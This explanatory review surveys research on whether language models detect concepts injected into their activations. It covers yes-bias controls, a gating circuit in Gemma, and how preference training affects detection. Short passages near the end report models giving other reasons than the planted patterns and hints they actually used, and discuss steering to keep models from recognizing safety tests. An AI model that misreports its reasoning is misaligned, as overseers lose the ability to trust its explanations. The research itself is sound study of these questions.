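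At some earlier layers, the models reported injections in themselves much more often than in other models. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence of "direct access" to internal states, rather than an inference that would work equally well for another model. They later noticed that the third-person prompt was much longer than the first-person one. When they wrote an equally long prompt in which the transcript showed a conversation with "yourself", the model's reports about itself became rare too, so prompt length could explain the gap.

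Lederman and Mahowald next tried a short third-person prompt, in which Qwen had to detect thoughts injected into a separate speaker called "Chat". Reports about Chat were much more common than with the long prompt, but at many settings still less common than Qwen's reports about itself. This gives the direct-access reading some support. But the role was unfamiliar and the results were sensitive to wording, which left them less confident in that reading than before. They still tentatively conclude that large open models seem able to introspect.

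When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting at the end of the user's message, Qwen's detection rates hardly changed, so leaving the injection on during the answer does not explain its yes answers. For large open models, the evidence rules out a general bias toward yes as the whole explanation, but a bias tied to the prompt accounts for many of the yes answers. At certain layers, there are still more yes answers than this bias explains, and the size of the excess depends heavily on how the researchers phrase the comparison.

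### Saying yes to make room for the concept

Yes-bias is one case of what Hahami and colleagues, following Morris and Plunkett, call causal bypassing. When researchers change an internal state to see whether the model's report changes too, the intervention may affect the report without acting through that state. For example, if a model trained to take risks describes itself as risk-seeking, it may be reporting its tendency, or the training may have taught it the behaviour and the description separately.

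Naming an injected concept is clearly vulnerable to this problem. Detecting an injection at first seemed to avoid it, because it was hard to see how a vector for "bread" could produce the claim "I detect an injected thought" except through the model's altered state.

Derek Shiller, whom Lindsey thanks for inspiring a control added to the paper, suggested how the model might answer "yes" without noticing the injection. The bread vector may carry an intention to talk about bread. The model might then answer "yes" because that lets it mention bread in the next sentence, whereas "No, I don't detect anything" leaves no natural way to bring it up. The 20-question control cannot detect this, because the vector would not produce extra "yes" answers to questions about spiders or Australia, where a "yes" does not lead to bread.

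Lindsey changed the last line of the prompt to "If not, tell me about a concept of your choice," so that Opus 4.1 could say no and still talk about the injected concept. The detection rate was 18% (9 of 50 trials), close to the original result of about 20%. If the model had been saying yes mainly so that it could mention the concept, the rate should have dropped. But with so few trials, a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed, and saying yes was still the quickest way to get to the concept.

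*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a stricter test on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. One of its seven prompts promised a reward for detection but a penalty for mentioning any concept, which gave the models less reason to say "yes" just to bring up the injected concept. Both models still detected injections at moderate rates and had no false positives. The same was true with Lindsey's "concept of your choice" wording, and with a prompt that understated the share of injection trials and told the model to be conservative. Two other prompts, one that hinted at what an injection might feel like and one that didn't explain injections at all, produced more false positives and fewer detections.

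The same study tested whether detected vectors simply point in a direction that means "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. If Gemma were only responding to a single "yes" direction, it could detect at most one of the two opposite injections. It detected both in 23.3% of the pairs. This is evidence against a single "yes" direction, but not against confusion, since a disturbance can confuse a model in either direction.

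Lindsey's two controls make it less likely that Claude says yes to everything under injection, or says yes only to bring up the concept. Neither tests for the bias that Lederman and Mahowald found in Qwen, where injection made the model accept false claims presented in the same experimental framing. One result hints at a similar bias in Claude. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection produced more yes answers, but hardly any of them suggested awareness of the injected concept. Claude might have detected the injection vaguely, or injection might have made it more willing to affirm odd claims about itself. Testing it on claims about hands or another model's thoughts, and reporting the logit differences, would help separate the two explanations. Claude's weights are not public, so Anthropic would have to run that test.

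## What does the model detect, and does that count as introspection?

The model might answer "yes" after an injection because it recognizes the concept, or because it detects only that something is odd and then guesses the concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue for the second explanation and call this kind of detection "content-agnostic".

Part of their evidence comes from wrong answers. A model that had detected the content of an injection should make wrong guesses that are close to it, such as "flour" for "bread". Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection but named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and in 74.8% of these answers it said "apple". "Apple" was also Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The word seems to be a default for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word". Qwen's other wrong guesses were still more concrete and more pleasant than the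 injected concepts.

The scoring weakens this argument somewhat. The judge was told to accept any guess in the same "semantic neighborhood" as the concept, so it would probably have accepted "flour" for "bread". The wrong guesses are therefore unrelated to the concept partly because the judge marked related ones correct. Even with this lenient scoring, Qwen named the concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, far below its peak detection rate of 54%.

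Lederman and Mahowald also tried to change naming without changing detection. In one experiment, they replaced the scripted "Ok." before the trial with the concept itself, such as "Bread." Neither model reported an injection when there was none. On trials with an injection, this priming improved naming more than detection at every layer. In Qwen, naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. The models can therefore get the name from a source other than the injection, though this is unsurprising when the word is already in the transcript.

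Stopping the injection before the answer hardly affected Qwen's detection rate, but it made Qwen mention the concept much less often. Much of its naming had apparently come from the vector pushing it towards the word as it wrote. However, the drop was clear only for injections at layers 50 to 90. There was no significant difference at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where the evidence for detection is best because Qwen reported injections in itself more readily than in another model.

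Qwen also took longer to name the injected concept correctly than to guess wrong. It often claimed a detection in its first word, and wrong guesses followed after about 12 words. Correct names took about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald think the model gives a default answer unless the injection is strong enough to push it to the right word. But the timing is also consistent with the model working out the name from a weak signal, which would be slow too.

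### Traces of the concept in earlier context

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found more information about content than this account suggests. The study used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. As a model reads, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token, and its attention layers use them to process later tokens. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed a first exchange, whose text was fixed. They then stopped the injection and asked the model about it, so any trace of the concept had to come from the stored keys and values.

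By default, the model almost always denied that a concept had been injected. The probability of a "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how earlier internal states can reach later computation and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of a "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only 0.8% without one.

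The evidence is mixed on whether the document taught the model where to look. With the same question, texts about gardening or human introspection helped much less, so the document's content did matter. But when the researchers asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", meaningless filler text worked best. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document made the results worse by raising false positives to 97%.

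To test for content, the researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They measured the result as mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

Here X is the injected concept and Y is the model's choice. The value is 0 if the choice does not depend on the injection, and log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if the choice is always right. It was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. Gaining 1.05 bits is like narrowing nine equally likely options to between four and five. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, which is like narrowing the nine options to about three. These figures come from an intermediate layer near the end of the model, because the signal weakens in the last few layers.

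The model's answers were more informative for some concepts than for others. When given the explanatory document, the model picked "programming" almost every time the researchers had injected it, but it also picked "programming" in 43% of all trials. It almost never identified cats or bread.

The model answered with a number from a shuffled list, so an urge to say the word cannot explain the result. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection may persist without the model recognizing them. The model could read "programming" from its stored vectors much as it reads any other earlier context. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Their data also leave it unclear how identifying a concept is linked to detecting an injection. Across the 24 prompts, the model identified concepts better where it was more sensitive to injections (r = 0.68). But two larger models showed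 no significant correlation, and the 1.66 bits came from a prompt where the model detected injections no better than chance.

### A circuit that turns off the default "No"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests how a model can use the content of an injection without being able to identify it. Uzay Macar and colleagues, with Lindsey as an adviser, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections using transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of a model's MLPs. A transcoder splits an MLP's output into many features, each responding to its own pattern.

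Some late-layer features, which the researchers call gates, push the model towards its default answer, "No". They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it. Other features, called evidence carriers, sit mostly in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as the activations move in a direction specific to that feature. Together they suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes".

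To test this, the researchers reset the top gates during injection trials to their activity without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied gate activity from injection trials into trials without an injection, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference. The injection therefore seems to work mainly by removing a "No", which is more specific than a general push towards "Yes".

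There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and removing the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly. Removing all the carriers that feed the strongest gate roughly doubled its activity at the usual injection strength. Some carriers respond to particular content, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections or informal transitions between sentences. Because they all converge on a common set of gates, detection can start from content and still produce a signal with little information about that content.

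Naming the injected concept depends on a largely separate pathway through later layers. When the researchers reset the gates but started the model's answer with a claim of detection, it still named the concept in 46.2% of trials, compared with 57.7% before the reset. This is consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's view that a model can detect an injection without being able to name the concept.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a similar division in its three smaller models, though not the same circuit. The researchers examined attention heads directly, because a transcoder may not match the model's own computation exactly. A group of 32 heads influenced whether the model reported an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which of ten positions it named. The researchers then combined the 32 heads' outputs from an injection at position A with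 the later heads' outputs from an injection at position B. The models named position B in 38–40% of trials and position A in only 3–5%. In Gemma 3 27B, no single head mattered much.

### Which training produces the ability

Gemma's base model reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. To find out which stage of post-training changes this, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage.

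The first stage after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. After this stage, the rate at which OLMo reported injections was 11.5 percentage points lower on injection trials than on control trials. The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, OLMo's detection rate was 9.8 points above its false positive rate, which was close to zero.

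The researchers then repeated this step on a small scale. DPO on 5,000 pairs produced a 14.4-point advantage for injection trials, while training the model to imitate only the preferred answers produced a 13.5-point disadvantage. The ability to detect injections therefore seems to depend on the contrast between good and bad answers. The subject of the answers mattered little, since every kind of data they tried worked to some extent. Models apparently acquire the ability without any training about introspection, but the researchers did not find out why preference training has this effect. The refusal behaviour that models learn in post-training, however, suppresses reports of injections.

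Gemma can detect far more injections than it normally reports. The researchers trained a "bias vector" and added it to the model's activations in every trial, with or without an injection. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. At the best layer, the detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting the injection and naming the concept rose by 54.7 points, with no false positives. Because the vector is the same in every trial, the information about whether there was an injection must come from the rest of the model. The researchers think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive in its reports.

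Rivera and Africa (2026), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned models to detect steering. According to Macar and colleagues' summary, accuracy on concepts outside the training set reached 95.5% for detection and 71.2% for naming, again with no false positives. These scores are much higher than Claude's 20%, but fine-tuning can build a new detector, so they are weaker evidence of what a model can do without it. Rivera and Africa also found that models could detect the steering without resisting it.

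### Three standards for introspection

Whether this ability counts as introspection depends partly on the definition. Comșa and Shanahan require only that a self-report be accurate and causally connected to the state it describes. Their example of introspection is a model that writes a sentence and then estimates its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. The estimate is causally connected to the temperature because the temperature affects the sentence, which the model then uses to make the estimate.

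However, someone reading the sentence could make the same estimate. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model generally reports a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the actual setting, and a low temperature when asked for a "factual" one. Lindsey's internality criterion excludes such cases.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, define introspection partly by comparison with an outsider. As Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) summarize it in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a self-report must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Some apparent successes fail this test. In one earlier experiment, models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations, but Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier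 could predict those labels equally well from the input alone.

Concept injection meets the condition of privileged access, because someone who reads only the prompt would have to guess. But Singh and colleagues regard privileged access as necessary but not sufficient, since a model also uses its hidden states to judge whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They therefore also require a second-order process, one that represents something about another internal state. This requirement is close to Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation.

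Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* argues that the looser definition would count ordinary self-regulation as introspection, even in systems that clearly do not introspect. It also argues that genuine introspection requires a persistent subject, which language models lack. No detection rate could answer this objection, because it concerns who has the thought, not how well a system reports it.

### An alarm and a guess

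In Lindsey's main experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so a correct "yes" cannot show which of the two the model is reporting. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt, "You are obsessed with X."

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, detecting some injections with very few false positives. But they also frequently reported an injection when the researchers had only manipulated the prompt. When the models could report a manipulated prompt as a separate option, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the two manipulations apart.

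Combined with Lederman and Mahowald's results, this gives sceptics a simple account of concept injection. The model detects that its state is unusual and outputs "yes". It then guesses the concept's name, and is right when the injected vector pushes it towards that word. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of its activations exceeded a threshold. Its reports would be accurate, depend on its internal state and give it privileged access, but the program would not represent its own state in any interesting sense.

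Whatever triggers the reports is sensitive to directions that mean something to the model, not just to the size of the change. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced concept vectors with random vectors of the same size, the probability that the model answered "yes" rose by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. They also note that manipulating the prompt changes a model's hidden states. A model that cannot tell prompt changes from injections may have access to its state but be wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can genuinely monitor its states without knowing where they came from.

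Lederman and Mahowald accept most of the sceptical account but still call the result introspection, because human introspection may work in a similar way. They cite Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), an influential review of research in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were not the real causes. They take it to show that people notice that something has happened in their minds and make up an explanation afterwards. Singh and colleagues cite the same review as a warning against trusting self-reports. Both uses are fair. If people introspect this way, it would be odd not to call it introspection when a model does the same, but the similarity gives no reason to believe the model's explanation.

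The Gemma circuit meets part of Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation. The gates are distinct from the injected concept, change when it is present, and affect the report. The "yes" therefore doesn't come directly from the concept vector, unlike "love" in Lindsey's thought experiment. But many of the gates respond to text that comes before or within negative answers in general. They seem to be part of a mechanism for saying "no", and nothing shows that they represent that the model has a particular thought. Singh and colleagues point out that a state can vary with another state without being about it. On present evidence, "detection of unusual internal states" describes the ability more accurately than "awareness of thoughts".

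### From planted concepts to ordinary reasoning

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) classifies self-reports partly by whether the reported state is internal and whether it is natural. An injected concept is internal but not natural. People who ask a model about itself usually want to know about natural states, such as its reasons for an answer or its goals.

The ability may not carry over to motives that shape an answer in the ordinary way. The circuit responds to activations that do not fit the context, and these motives are part of the model's normal processing, so they might not trigger it.

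Research on ordinary reasoning is not encouraging either. In two experiments, models had to report what had actually influenced their answers, rather than a foreign disturbance, and they mostly failed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was the first option. The models picked up the pattern and favoured the first option, but they generally gave other reasons when asked to explain their choices. In the other experiment, researchers planted hints in the prompt, which the models used but acknowledged in only a minority of their written reasoning.

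Some results are better evidence of introspection. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different factors, and the models then reported those weights accurately. But Singh and colleagues note that the models may have been recalling stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing the decision. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing whether such a report is grounded by checking whether the model uses shared computational structure to make the decision and to describe it. Concept injection does not allow this check because it involves no decision for the model to explain.

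In a preliminary experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether a model could detect something closer to a motive. They used a version of their Qwen model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. In one condition, they injected a vector for the difference between the misaligned and original versions. In the other, the misaligned version processed the first exchange and the original model answered the question. The probability of a "yes" to the detection question rose by only 2.0 and 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 16.6 and 11.9 points on control questions with no clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The researchers do not count the result as detection.

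A model's correct report of the planted concept "bread" is therefore little reason to trust its account of its own motives, but it is a reason not to assume that steering goes unnoticed. This matters because researchers have proposed steering as a way to stop models from recognizing safety tests. Macar and colleagues recommend using self-reported detection only as an auxiliary signal where safety is at stake.
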